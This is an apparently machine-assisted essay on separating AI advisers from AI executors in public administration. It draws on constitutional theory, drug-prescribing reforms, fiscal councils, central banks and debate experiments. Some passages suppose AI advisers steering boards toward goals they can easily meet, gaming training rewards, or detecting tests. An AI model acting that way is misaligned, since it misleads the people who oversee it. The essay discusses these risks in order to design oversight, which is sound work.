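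In *The Administrative State* (1948), Dwight Waldo raised a deeper objection by challenging the view among writers on administration that efficiency is neutral. A method is efficient only for some purpose, and somebody has to decide which burdens to count. A booking system can look efficient if nobody counts the hours that patients spend on buses. Waldo later used this argument against Simon. Deciding means choosing between alternatives, and choosing brings in values, so no decision is purely factual. Simon could accept this, since he had claimed only that a decision's factual premises differ from its value premises.

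The distinction between the two kinds of question still holds, and so does the democratic claim that people who answer to the public should settle questions of value. But the two kinds won't stay in separate offices. An executor will regularly run into value questions, and having a separate adviser won't stop it from settling them, so it needs a rule for sending them back to the board.

The precedent also draws its boundary between deciding and administering, rather than between advising and carrying out. Wilson's and Goodnow's politicians had the authority to decide, which an AI adviser lacks, and ministers have long taken advice on policy from the same civil servants who carry it out. Under this division, the board's role is politics and the role of both AI systems is administration. The precedent is therefore a strong reason to keep authorisation with the board, but hardly a reason to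 use two separate AI systems.

### What makes separation work

Separation seems to work among people when the parties have different interests, neither controls the other's appointment or resources, each can refuse to go along with the other, and an outsider can settle their disputes. The health authority could run its adviser and executor on copies of one model, or buy them from rival developers.

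Copies of one model poorly meet the requirement for separate interests, because a prompt that tells one of them to be suspicious doesn't give it anything to gain or lose. Virginia's constitution in Madison's day barred almost everyone from exercising the powers of two branches at once, and using copies of one model in both roles comes close to breaking that rule. The Institute for Law & AI describes how this could affect a whole government. AI systems making decisions throughout the US executive branch could apply the president's preferences to every decision, a degree of central control that was never feasible with human officials.

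Rival developers have different interests, but mainly in sales. The company that sells the adviser gains when the board loses faith in the other company's executor. Both companies gain when the authority uses more AI, so their rivalry wouldn't expose the models' shared bias towards AI. Madison wanted to tie "the interest of the man" to the rights of his office. The board could try something similar by paying the adviser's developer for each of the adviser's complaints that it upholds, though it would probably have to read many weak ones.

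Madison thought that judges who depended on the legislature for their pay would be independent in name only. *Federalist 48* identifies the legislature as the branch to guard against because it alone had access to "the pockets of the people", and its powers were so hard to define that it could disguise its encroachments on the other branches. In the health authority, the executor is in that position. It has the budget and the data, and it is often hard to tell whether a booking rule is still about means rather than goals.

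If the two systems are copies of the same model, one developer retrains and prices both and can withdraw them. If they come from rival developers, the contracts are separate, but that helps only if different people hold them. If the operations manager, whose bonus depends on waiting lists, can cancel the adviser's contract, the adviser's developer has a reason to please that manager. Madison accepted that other branches would appoint judges because a permanent post would soon "destroy all sense of dependence" on whoever had given it. The board could protect the adviser's independence in a similar way by signing a multi-year contract that only the board can end. It could also give the adviser its own access to the booking data.

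It is easy to give each system the power to refuse, even when both are copies of the same model. The software could be set to move money between clinics only when both approve. But copies share errors, so one would seldom reject what the other proposed, and a rival company's model would probably reject it only somewhat more often.

The executor's refusals matter too. Fisher points out in *Liberty by Design* that institutions often avoid illegal acts because their employees might refuse to take part. Automation could remove that check. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) makes a related argument about the US constitution, whose framers assumed that officials with different perspectives would resist each other. If a manager told booking clerks to shorten the list by removing everyone who had missed a phone call, some would object and one might call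 a newspaper. An AI executor would object only if its developer had trained it to, and a hundred copies would all respond the same way. Buying the two systems from different developers would at least prevent one company's training from determining how both respond.

*The Separation of Powers* reports that Locke and Montesquieu expected each branch to defend its own powers through negotiation and statecraft, and that the view that the Supreme Court should settle such disputes took hold in America only in 1926. AI systems have little to bargain with, so they need an outside referee more than Madison's branches did. The board can act as that referee because it can overrule or replace either system. Its problem is much easier than Madison's, since only the voters stood above all three branches in his design. Few disputes would reach the board if the two systems were copies of each other, but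 more would if they were rivals, and board members would then need staff who understood both systems well enough to say which was right.

Copies of one model can therefore formally meet the last two conditions with little benefit from either. Rival systems can come fairly close to meeting all four, but mostly because of how the authority writes its contracts.

### An adviser without a veto

An adviser that can't block decisions is not a branch of government. In Montesquieu's scheme, such advisers served the king. As Vile describes it, the legislature could not put the monarch on trial, but it could impeach the counsellors whose bad advice he had followed. Modern fiscal councils are also advisers, since they assess government budgets but can't block them.

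Such an adviser does not restrain the executor. If the booking system starts favouring quick operations to hit its target, the adviser can only tell the board, and only if somebody shows it the data. The executor has to be restrained by other means, such as spending limits and the board's ability to switch it off.

The adviser's influence has no formal limits. A legislature passes laws by open votes, so people can see its power and organise against it. An adviser whose rankings the board always approves has similar power without any of the safeguards Madison would have wanted. The label "only advice" may make the board less careful.

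It is also hard to hold an AI adviser liable in the way Montesquieu described for counsellors. If the board dropped any adviser whose recommended goal failed, advisers would again be rewarded for recommending easy goals. It is better to judge the advice, as in MONA, without regard to what happened afterwards.

Giving the adviser a veto would make it more like a branch of government, but Madison had doubts about giving even the president an absolute veto. He thought a president might use it too weakly on ordinary occasions and abuse it on extraordinary ones. An AI adviser with a veto would share in authorisation, and a biased one could block every goal except the one it favoured. A power to delay seems safer. The adviser could hold up a large transfer, or a change in how the executor interprets the goal, until the board had read its objection and voted. A simple majority could overrule the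 adviser, so it would have a small check on the executor and none on the board.

### Separating algorithmic powers

Several writers have applied these ideas to AI. Chang named the parts of his framework after the three branches of government. *Digital Gorilla* treats AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and proposes checks and balances among the four.

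Hamilton Mann, who chairs the Artificial Integrity Institute, applies the separation of powers to AI systems themselves. *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers* (Mann, 2026) asks what happens when a single algorithm sets the rules for its own operation, carries them out, and decides whether its results are acceptable. Mann wants practical checks and balances to protect the organisations that use AI and the people it affects. In an interview with Rosenstein, *Three Questions for Hamilton Mann, Author of Trias Algorithmica*, he compares the powers of AI systems to those of government. AI systems have something like legislative power, because the rules they induce shape how people think and behave; executive power when they act, as AI agents increasingly do on their own; and judicial power when people treat their output as the only possible conclusion.

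The first comparison is loose, since a parliament's laws bind people, while a health board can ignore a recommendation. An adviser has legislative power only if the board habitually defers to it. Mann's third power is the more useful addition, because the adviser–executor split leaves it out. At the end of the year, somebody has to judge whether the authority met its goal. The executor would be judging its own work, and the adviser would have a reason to report that the goal it recommended was a good one. Following Mann, the authority would give that job to neither, and its auditors seem the obvious choice.

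In *rosehadshar's Shortform*, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, considers three possible purposes for checks and balances. They could stop any one actor from getting too much power, prevent unchecked power, or preserve "something like kindness, integrity, alignment in the overall system". She prefers the third, which requires different things in different relationships. Between equals, such as two citizens or two states, it requires rules and some way to enforce them. Between parties at different levels, such as a government and its citizens, it requires good information in both directions and something that keeps the stronger party aligned with the weaker, for instance hard leverage on each side.

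The adviser and the executor are roughly equals, but the board is not on equal terms with either. If the greater danger is that people gradually lose control of their goals, separating the two systems addresses the wrong relationship. The board's leverage depends on whether it could manage without either system. Once the last clerk who can run the bookings has retired, the board has much less leverage, no matter how many developers it buys from.

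Hadshar is hopeful about rules that AI systems verifiably follow, which would be a stronger check than any human official has offered. But she notes that perfect enforcement makes it much more important to get the rules right and to have a good process for changing them. An executor that could never depart from the board's target could not make an exception for a patient whose case nobody had foreseen. She also told Qureshi in a podcast interview that checks that evolved over centuries to work at human speed may not work for AI. An adviser that reviews the executor once a quarter could be thousands of decisions behind.

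### Tyranny and shared error

A critic could accept all this and still say that Madison solved a different problem. His branches restrain each other because the people in them want different things. If they all wanted the same mistaken thing, no one would oppose it. Suppose the health authority's two systems come from rival companies, have separate contracts, and can each delay the other, but both give too little weight to care for the dying. They would meet every condition as well as two AI systems can, but neither would object if the board forgot dying patients.

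The criticism is right about errors that have nothing to do with anyone's interests, but it is too strong as a general claim, because interests cause many errors, including some of those behind the Bay of Pigs. Waldron's case for governing in stages also doesn't depend on rivalry. If the board must see the advice and vote before it releases the money, its members get a chance to notice what is missing, even when the same model gives the advice and carries out the decision. *The Classic Concept* calls the American system an architecture for learning, partly because none of its branches ranks above the others.

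Madison came closest to addressing shared error in his discussion of majorities. A majority with a common interest can oppress everyone else through every branch at once, even when the government is divided. His remedy was a large country with so many interests and sects that an unjust majority would rarely form. The equivalent for the health board is a wider range of advisers, which is hard to get from AI while the leading models make so many of the same mistakes. On care for the dying, the board would probably learn more from a few hospice nurses than from a third model.

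## Evidence from institutions that split advice from execution

In much of East Asia, doctors used to sell the drugs they prescribed, at a profit. Taiwan and South Korea set out to end this around 2000, and researchers measured the effect on prescriptions. Their results are some of the best evidence on whether advice improves when the adviser no longer carries it out. Governments have divided other jobs for similar reasons. Many have set up fiscal councils to make or check their economic forecasts, many set a target for the central bank but let the bank decide interest rates, and New Zealand moved policy advice out of the departments that ran public services.

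### Doctors who profit from their prescriptions

Doctors who sell drugs tend to prescribe a lot of them, especially to insured patients. This doesn't prove that profit is the reason, because a considerate doctor might also choose cheaper drugs for patients who pay the whole bill themselves.

Lu (2014), in *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions*, found a way to tell these explanations apart. In 2010, Lu and an assistant visited top-rated hospitals in Beijing, posing as relatives of a patient who lived in another region. They randomly varied whether they told the doctor that the patient had government insurance or none, and whether they said they would buy the drugs at the hospital or elsewhere. Doctors' pay often depended on their hospital's revenue, so they had little to gain from a purchase elsewhere.

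When doctors stood to gain from their prescriptions, those prescriptions cost 43% more for insured patients than for uninsured ones, but insurance made no difference when doctors had nothing to gain. If doctors had been considering patients' budgets, the gap would have appeared in both cases, so self-interest is the better explanation. One of the two imaginary patients had a raised level of a blood fat, but medical guidelines didn't call for drugs. Doctors who stood to gain were more likely to prescribe this patient unneeded drugs if the patient was insured (64%) than if not (40%). The testers who described the patients to doctors knew which story they were telling, though they followed a script that left them little room to influence the doctor.

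Lu also describes a later experiment by Currie and colleagues, in which removing doctors' financial interest had a stronger effect than making patients better informed. This fits with Salvi and colleagues' finding that a warning about sponsored books did little to protect shoppers.

Taiwan's reform began in March 1997 and spread from district to district. It barred doctors from dispensing drugs themselves and from owning outside pharmacies. But a clinic could still sell drugs through an on-site pharmacy with a licensed pharmacist. The doctor paid the pharmacist a salary and kept the profit.

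*Moral Hazard and Economies of Scope in Physician Ownership of Complementary Medical Services* (Chen, Gertler and Yang, 2013) uses insurance claims from 1997 to 2000 to compare clinics that lost the right to sell drugs under a reform with nearby clinics that had a pharmacy all along. Before the reform, both groups treated similar patients in similar ways. Afterwards, drug spending fell by 7.1% relative to the comparison group in clinics that stayed without a pharmacy, but didn't fall in clinics that opened one. This implies that owning a pharmacy led doctors to prescribe about 7.6% more. As a check, the study also examined children and elderly patients, whom the reform exempted, and found little or no change.

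The effect on the whole country was much smaller. About 35% of clinics already had a pharmacy, and 38% of the rest opened one, mostly busy clinics that could afford a pharmacist. Pharmacists' monthly pay rose from US$625 to US$1,870. Doctors who could no longer sell drugs ordered slightly more diagnostic tests. Drug spending fell by 1.7% and total outpatient spending by 0.5%. Early figures from the first cities had looked far better, perhaps because many clinics hadn't yet found a way around the rule.

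In Taiwan, then, hiring a pharmacist made no difference when the doctor still kept the profit. A health authority would be in much the same position as a patient at a clinic with its own pharmacist if it bought its advising AI and its executing AI as separate products from one provider and paid that provider for each booking.

From July 2000, a stricter rule in South Korea barred doctors from dispensing drugs to outpatients and pharmacists from prescribing them. *Pharmaceutical Reform In South Korea And The Lessons It Provides* (Kim and Ruger, 2008) explains that the government wanted to cut spending and the misuse of drugs, especially antibiotics. South Korea had the world's highest rate of penicillin resistance.

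Antibiotics are a good test of whether the advice improved, because they can cure bacterial infections but do nothing against viruses. Park, Soumerai, Adams and colleagues (2005) examined 50,999 episodes of illness at 1,372 clinics before and after the reform. According to a summary of their study, *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing*, the share of patients with viral illnesses who got antibiotics fell from 80.8% to 72.8%. For bacterial illnesses, it fell only from 91.6% to 89.7%. So the reform mainly reduced prescriptions that patients didn't need, as one would expect if profit had been distorting the advice. But doctors who no longer sold antibiotics still prescribed them to most patients with a virus, probably out of habit or because the patients expected them.

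It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from separating the two jobs. In November 1999, the government started reimbursing drugs at the price doctors and hospitals actually paid. Chung and Kim's *Interest Groups' Influence over Drug Pricing Policy Reform in South Korea* points out that this officially removed the profit on drugs before the separation began. In practice, drug companies kept giving discounts under the table. A later review, *Antibiotic control policies in South Korea, 2000-2013*, reports that antibiotic prescribing for coughs, colds and similar infections fell from 72.9% in 2002 to 42.7% in 2013. By then the government was also reviewing doctors' use of antibiotics and publishing information about it, which may have helped more than the separation did.

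Doctors went on strike over the reform several times in 2000, disrupting the health system for about ten months. To placate them, the government raised their fees by a total of 44% and exempted injectable drugs from the rule. Kim and Ruger report that the average number of drugs per case fell only from 6.09 to 5.80, while the cost of drugs per case rose by 11.8% as doctors turned to pricier brands. Some foreign drug companies were giving doctors sizable benefits as advertising. Hospitals also sold more services that insurance didn't cover and whose prices the government didn't regulate. These services' share of profits in general hospitals rose from 19% to 26%. Patients had to make an extra trip to get their medicine.

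China had similar trouble when it tried to change doctors' incentives without removing pharmacies from hospitals. *Physician Agency in China* (2019) studied a requirement to reduce drugs' share of medical spending. Doctors spent less on drugs and more on everything else, so total spending stayed the same. This happened only with insured patients. Public hospitals later lost their 15% mark-up on drugs. According to *The VIP Effect in Medicine*, this shifted their doctors' incentives towards other services.

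An AI executor that can no longer give goal advice might likewise influence the board through how it summarises its data and which problems it reports first. A split that covers only formal advice could leave much of this influence in place.

### When it pays to split diagnosis from treatment

Medical treatment is a credence good, a good or service whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses car repairs to explain the problem. If a mechanic replaces the engine when a small adjustment would have fixed the car, the car runs just as well as it would have after the adjustment, so the owner can't tell whether the expensive repair was necessary.

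Many experts seem to take advantage of this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes an experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. The other 130 told the truth even though they could have earned more by lying, so a conflict of interest doesn't make every expert's advice bad.

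A health board is in a weaker position than the car owner. If it chooses shorter waiting lists as its goal, it can see whether the lists get shorter, but it may never learn whether screening would have been a better one.

Splitting the two jobs isn't always necessary. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, competition can keep experts honest if customers are alike, are committed to having the repair done by whoever made the diagnosis, and either can verify which repair they got or are protected by a law against inadequate repairs. If customers can verify the repair, prices settle where the expert earns the same profit on each type of repair. For example, if an adjustment costs a garage £100 and a new engine costs it £2,000, it might charge £200 and £2,100. It then makes £100 either way and gains nothing by lying.

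The developer of an AI adviser could copy this. In the simulation with thousands of health boards, the system met 90% of waiting-list targets and 50% of screening targets, and it earned one point for each target it met. If it instead earned 1.11 points (1/0.9) for meeting a waiting-list target and 2 points (1/0.5) for meeting a screening target, either goal would earn it one point on average, so it would gain nothing by steering boards towards waiting lists.

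This correction would be imperfect because boards differ. If the system had a 95% chance of meeting a board's waiting-list target, its expected reward would be 1.06 points, and it would still have a small reason to recommend that goal. Equal rewards also remove the reason to give bad advice without rewarding good advice. Customers can avoid a garage whose prices give it a reason to lie, but a health board can't see what a developer rewarded during training.

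The simpler remedy is to have one expert make the diagnosis and another do the repair. Winand Emons, in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, says this works unless the two collude, because the first expert has nothing to gain from recommending unnecessary repairs and the second may fix only what the first has found. But it works badly when having one expert do both jobs costs less. Once a mechanic has opened a gearbox to find the fault, it makes little sense to close it and have another garage open it again.

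Let q be the share of customers who would otherwise pay for an unnecessary repair, h the cost of that repair, and s the extra cost of using two experts. If the separate diagnosis is accurate and honest, splitting the jobs pays when

q × h > s

If an unnecessary repair costs £1,000 and opening the gearbox twice adds £300, separating diagnosis from repair is worthwhile only if more than 30% of customers would have been cheated. Cheating can be that common. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a field experiment in which more than half of the repairs mechanics carried out were unnecessary.

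Prescribing and dispensing are easier to split. Chen and colleagues looked for benefits of having both in one clinic, such as fewer avoidable complications or patients with diabetes or high blood pressure taking their medicines more reliably, but found none. A pharmacist can fill a prescription without repeating the examination, so s is small. For goal advice, s could be large because it would include anything the executor learns from running the bookings that a separate adviser wouldn't know.

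### Fiscal councils

A finance ministry that plans the budget has a reason to forecast fast growth, since growth raises tax revenue and makes spending plans look affordable. In *Over-optimism in forecasts by official budget agencies and its implications* (2011), Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, budget balances were worse than forecast by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead.

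The bias was larger during booms, when governments tended to assume the boom would last. It was also larger in euro countries, which were supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. A government that expected to break the limit could either cut spending or forecast more growth, and forecasting more growth was much easier. The health board could create the same temptation by setting a strict target and letting the executor forecast whether it will meet that target.

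Since the early 2000s, panels of outside experts have estimated Chile's trend growth and the long-run price of copper, a major source of government revenue, and the government has used their figures in its budget. Frankel found that Chile avoided the over-optimism common in government forecasts, even in booms, and that it saved money while copper was expensive. The experts supply only these two estimates, which a government would otherwise be tempted to inflate, and don't advise Chile on how to spend its money.

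Other countries have gone further and set up permanent fiscal councils. About 50 countries had one by 2021, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) found less bias in euro countries where an independent body provided forecasts. *Independent fiscal councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) found that countries with councils tended to have more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and to comply better with their fiscal rules. Earlier IMF work by Debrun and Kinda suggested that having a council wasn't enough without features such as legal independence and a presence in public debate.

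These are comparisons between countries, not experiments. A government that already wants honest budgets is more likely to create a council, so the council may get credit for improvements that would have happened anyway. Optimistic forecasts also remain common. The IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* of October 2024 reported that public debt has ended up, on average, about 10 percentage points of GDP higher than projected five years earlier.

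Independent forecasters make honest mistakes too. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which took over the official forecasts from the Treasury in 2010, spent years predicting that productivity growth would soon recover from the financial crisis. It didn't, and in 2017 the OBR substantially lowered its forecast. The OBR had no budget to defend, but it shared this expectation with many other economists. An AI adviser with no stake in the outcome could also share a mistaken belief with the executor, especially if the two were trained on similar data.

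Councils cost little to run compared with the budgets they check. Their main weakness is that governments can ignore or dismantle them. Hungary's council criticised a new government's budget plans in 2010 and soon lost its staff. In September 2022, the UK government announced about £45 billion of unfunded tax cuts without an OBR forecast. Investors sold government bonds, and the government abandoned most of the cuts within weeks. The investors' reaction gave politicians a reason to take the missing forecast seriously, but a health board that skipped its adviser's report would face no comparable pressure.

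Most councils also avoid advising on goals. By law, the OBR can't consider what alternative policies would do, so it can't tell a chancellor that a different budget would be better. The Dutch planning bureau, the CPB, has a wider role. Since 1986 it has offered to calculate the economic effects of parties' election programmes, so voters can compare how each would affect, for example, employment, the deficit and household incomes. The CPB doesn't say which programme is best, but its choice of measures probably affects what parties promise, since a party gets little credit for benefits that the CPB doesn't count.

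### Central banks

The argument for independent central banks starts from a conflict between what a government wants now and what it will want later. Before an election, it may be tempted to cut interest rates to create jobs, even at the cost of higher inflation. Kydland and Prescott (1977) and Barro and Gordon (1983) showed why this fails once people expect it. In a simple version, the government chooses inflation π to minimise

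π² + λ(y − k)²

where π is measured from the ideal rate, y is how far output is above normal, k is how far above normal the government would like it to be, and λ (lambda) is how much it cares about output. Only unexpected inflation raises output, so y = π − πᵉ, where πᵉ is the inflation people expect. The government's best choice is π = λ(k − y). But people see this coming and set wages and prices accordingly. There is then no surprise, y is zero, and inflation is λk. If λ is 0.5 and k is 4%, the country gets 2 percentage points of extra inflation and no extra output. A bank that cared only about inflation would avoid this.

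This result doesn't show who should choose the bank's goal. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer drew the now standard distinction between goal independence, a bank's freedom to choose its own aims, and instrument independence, its freedom to set interest rates to reach them. They argued that central banks should have only instrument independence, because elected politicians should decide what monetary policy is for.

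A study using existing ratings of industrial countries' central bank laws found that inflation tended to be lower where the central bank had a legal duty to keep prices stable and control over its policy instruments. Freedom from government influence over appointments seemed to matter less. The sample was small, and the economist Adam Posen argued that strong opposition to inflation, especially from banks and other financial firms, leads to both low inflation and an independent central bank. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) found that central bank laws predicted inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, a better predictor was how often governments replaced the bank's governor.

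Turkey shows what can happen when a central bank has a sensible goal but no real control over its instruments. President Erdoğan, who wanted low interest rates, dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021. The official inflation target stayed at 5%, but inflation passed 80% in 2022.

Britain's arrangement is close to what Debelle and Fischer recommended. Since 1997 the government has set the inflation target and the Bank of England has set interest rates. The governor must write a public letter of explanation if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. The European Central Bank has more freedom over its goal, since the EU treaties require price stability but let the bank define it.

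Instrument independence still leaves some decisions about values to unelected officials. After an energy shock, a central bank can bring inflation down in one year with many job losses or in three years with fewer, and the target usually doesn't specify which. A hospital booking system may likewise have to choose between cataract operations and hip repairs without a goal that specifies which should come first. One remedy is for politicians to revise the goal when they disagree with the bank's choices. New Zealand's government added employment to its central bank's objectives in 2018, and the next government removed it in 2023.

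Central banks also advise on their own goals. Canada's government and its central bank renew their inflation target about every five years, after the bank publishes research on the alternatives. Before the 2021 renewal, the bank compared several frameworks and favoured keeping the existing approach. This may have been the right answer, or the bank may have preferred a target it already knew how to hit. But other economists could check the published research, and the bank couldn't adopt a target without the government's agreement. Central banking therefore supports keeping authorisation away from the executor, as the division between politics and administration does, but it offers little support for separating the adviser from the executor.

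### New Zealand

New Zealand came closest to testing a split between advice on what government should do and the work of doing it. In the 1980s, its Treasury worried about "provider capture", in which a department that runs a service recommends more of that service. A department that builds roads, for example, might be slow to suggest railways. The State Sector Act 1988 made department heads responsible for their own staff and results. Over the next decade, governments split many large departments into small ministries that gave advice and separate agencies that delivered services.

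The Ministry of Transport, which had thousands of staff, became a small policy ministry after most of its operations moved to separate safety agencies and other bodies. A 1990 law separated the Ministry of Defence, which advises the government and buys major equipment, from the armed forces. In 1995 the government split the Department of Justice into a policy ministry and separate departments for courts and prisons.

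Nobody ran an experiment like Lu's on these departments, and the reforms came at the same time as new budgeting rules, employment contracts and privatisations. There is therefore no good estimate of how biased the old departments' advice was or whether the new ministries gave better advice.

The evidence on drawbacks comes mainly from official reviews. Allen Schick, an American expert on public budgeting, assessed the reforms for the government in *The Spirit of Reform* (1996). He thought they had made government more efficient, but he worried that managers would treat their contracts as checklists and neglect whatever the contracts left out. The *Review of the Centre* (2001), by an official advisory group, found that the public sector had become too fragmented. Dozens of agencies each answered for their own results, and none could easily handle problems that crossed their boundaries, such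 as those of a family that needed help with housing, health and income.

New Zealand then reversed some of these splits. In 2001 it merged the ministry that advised on social policy with the department that paid benefits, and in 2003 the courts department rejoined the Ministry of Justice. The Public Service Act 2020 replaced the 1988 law and made it easier for departments to work together. But the Ministry of Defence is still separate from the armed forces.

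Fragmentation had several causes, including the number of agencies, so the reviews don't show that separating advice from delivery was itself a mistake. But the mergers suggest that ministers came to see the loss of coordination as worse than the risk of capture, at least in welfare and the courts. A health authority with one adviser and one executor would have a much smaller coordination problem than a government with dozens of agencies.

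### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson for AI from the prescribing reforms is that separating advice from execution helps only if it ends the adviser's stake. An AI adviser's stake can come from what its training rewarded or from what its provider earns. Giving the adviser a separate name, prompt or contract removes neither, much as on-site pharmacists in Taiwan left doctors' drug profits intact. The Taiwanese estimate of 7.6% can't be used to predict the size of an AI system's bias, because the model isn't paid for selling drugs as the doctors were.

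Lu's design would be easier to use on AI than on doctors. Researchers could give a model the same question from 1,000 imaginary health boards, telling it in half the cases that it will run the bookings and in the other half that another company's system will. If it recommended waiting lists more often when told it would run the bookings, the health authority would have direct evidence of a conflict of interest. A null result would be less conclusive, because the model might have detected the test, or training might have led it to recommend easy goals no matter who carries them out.

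Fiscal councils depend on having their forecasts regularly checked against results, which lets a council build a reputation for accuracy and can make a ministry that ignores it look foolish. Advice about goals mostly can't be checked this way. The health authority could still check the forecasts behind its goals, such as how many operations £20 million will buy. Following Chile's example, it could take those numbers from an independent source even if a single system did everything else. But it couldn't use results to check the judgement that 3,000 years of life across the region matter more than 1,800 in the poorest districts.

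Some of the drawbacks of separating advice from execution apply only to people. An AI adviser won't go on strike for ten months if it loses its role in execution, although its provider might raise the price. Adding a separate AI also doesn't require a new building or chief executive. But people bring protections that a model may lack. Most of the Swiss dentists were honest even though they both advised and treated patients, perhaps because they cared about their patients or their profession. The head of a fiscal council can resign in protest and tell a newspaper why.

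The central bank model is attractive for AI because it lets the executor share what it knows about goals while someone else sets them. It works partly because inflation is a single number that statisticians outside the bank measure. If the health authority copied it, the auditors should measure the waiting list, and the executor should have to explain publicly any large miss. But a target that leaves out pain, or patients who haven't yet seen a family doctor, gives the executor far more room to make value judgments than a central bank has.

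Most of these institutions make forecasts or advise on how to reach a given goal. Doctors and patients usually agree that the patient should get better. The OBR is not allowed to compare alternative budgets, while the CPB lets people with different aims compare the same forecasts. Central banks do advise on their targets, but within a narrow range. New Zealand's policy ministries advised ministers on what to aim for, but nobody measured whether separation made that advice less biased. The case for separate goal advice therefore rests on an analogy with prescriptions and budget forecasts, where researchers could at least tell when the advice was wrong.

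## Opposed advisers and AI debate

Fiscal councils and Taiwan's prescribing reform were both meant to leave the adviser with nothing to gain from the advice. In a lawsuit, by contrast, each side hires a lawyer who openly wants it to win, and the judge decides after hearing both. A health board could copy this by asking one AI adviser to argue for shorter waiting lists and another to argue for screening. The board would know which way each adviser was biased, and each would have a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

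### Why two partisans may work harder than one neutral adviser

Opposed advisers may also look harder for evidence, as the economists Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) showed in *Advocates*. Suppose the authority currently splits its £20 million evenly between waiting lists and screening. There may be evidence for moving all the money to waiting lists, and separate evidence for moving it all to screening. Each search costs an investigator K and succeeds with probability x. If just one search succeeds, the board moves the money. If both succeed, or neither does, it keeps the even split. The board can't see how hard anyone searched, so it pays a bonus, w, that depends only on its final decision.

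A single investigator gets the bonus if the board moves the money in either direction. One search earns xw on average. Two searches earn 2x(1 − x)w, because the chance that exactly one succeeds is 2x(1 − x). The second search therefore adds only

x(1 − 2x)w

since evidence on both sides brings the board back to the even split and loses the bonus. Two advocates don't have this problem. Each gets a bonus only if the money moves to his or her own side, and a search makes that happen with probability x(1 − x). To make both searches worthwhile, the bonus must be at least

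one investigator: K / [x(1 − 2x)]

two advocates: K / [x(1 − x)] each

If a search costs £10,000 and succeeds 30% of the time, a single investigator needs a bonus of about £83,000 to search both sides, and collects £35,000 on average for two searches that cost £20,000. Each advocate searches one side, needs a bonus of about £48,000, and collects £10,000 on average, which just covers the search. If the chance of success is 50% or higher, no bonus of this kind will get a single investigator to search both sides.

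A single investigator who found evidence on both sides would also gain by hiding the evidence for one side. An advocate would hide unfavourable evidence too, but the opposing advocate would be looking for it.

*Partisan Advocates*, a later theoretical paper, finds that partisans are still cheaper to hire than impartial agents when the employer can pay for evidence instead of decisions.

AI developers don't need to save money on bonuses, because training rewards are free, but they face the same incentive problem. A system rewarded whenever it changes a board's mind would tend to learn to stop searching once it finds one good argument. A developer could avoid this by rewarding a neutral adviser for accurate forecasts, whatever the board decides. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument would then no longer apply, and the main reason to use opposed advisers would be that they can catch each other's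 errors.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI that knows more than they do. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers to a question, taking turns to make short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser, so each system improves by practising against the other.

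The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Suppose one adviser uses a 40-page calculation to support its claim that screening would add 3,000 years of life. The board can't check 40 pages. But if page 12 assumes that 80% of people will attend, and only 55% attended last time, the other adviser can point to that assumption, and the board then has only one figure to check. The first adviser has the harder task because it must be able to defend every page.

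In an early test by Irving and his co-authors, the judge was a program that was shown only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% when two debaters chose them.

Most later experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. This is a weak baseline because the consultant resembles an adviser whose interests have nothing to do with the truth, and a board that could get an honest, neutral adviser would do better. So even if debate beats consultancy, that doesn't show that two opposed advisers are better than one neutral one. Open consultancy is a tougher comparison, in which the single adviser chooses which answer to defend.

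### Debates with human judges

Some of the best results come from debates in which the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about a science-fiction story that only the debaters had read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. But the debaters could quote the story, so some of the gain probably came from the quotations rather than from the debaters arguing against each other.

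Board members usually already have opinions about goals, which makes experiments on contested claims more relevant. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims, for example about cloth masks, before and after questioning either two opposed AI debaters or one AI consultant. Over 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

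A lone adviser (consultancy) did the most damage when it argued for a falsehood to judges who had started with the correct answer, and only 49% of them kept it. Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points under consultancy and rose by 6.9 under debate. Sceptics improved under both methods, with no statistically significant difference between the two.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three turns each of up to 100 words. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a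 change that could easily be due to chance.

Judges in the debate group began below the 50% expected from chance and ended only modestly above it. Some of the rise may have come from judges who guessed wrong at first and then guessed again. More confident judges were right more often. In the sessions where people watched a debate, 61% of judges ended with the right answer, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident.

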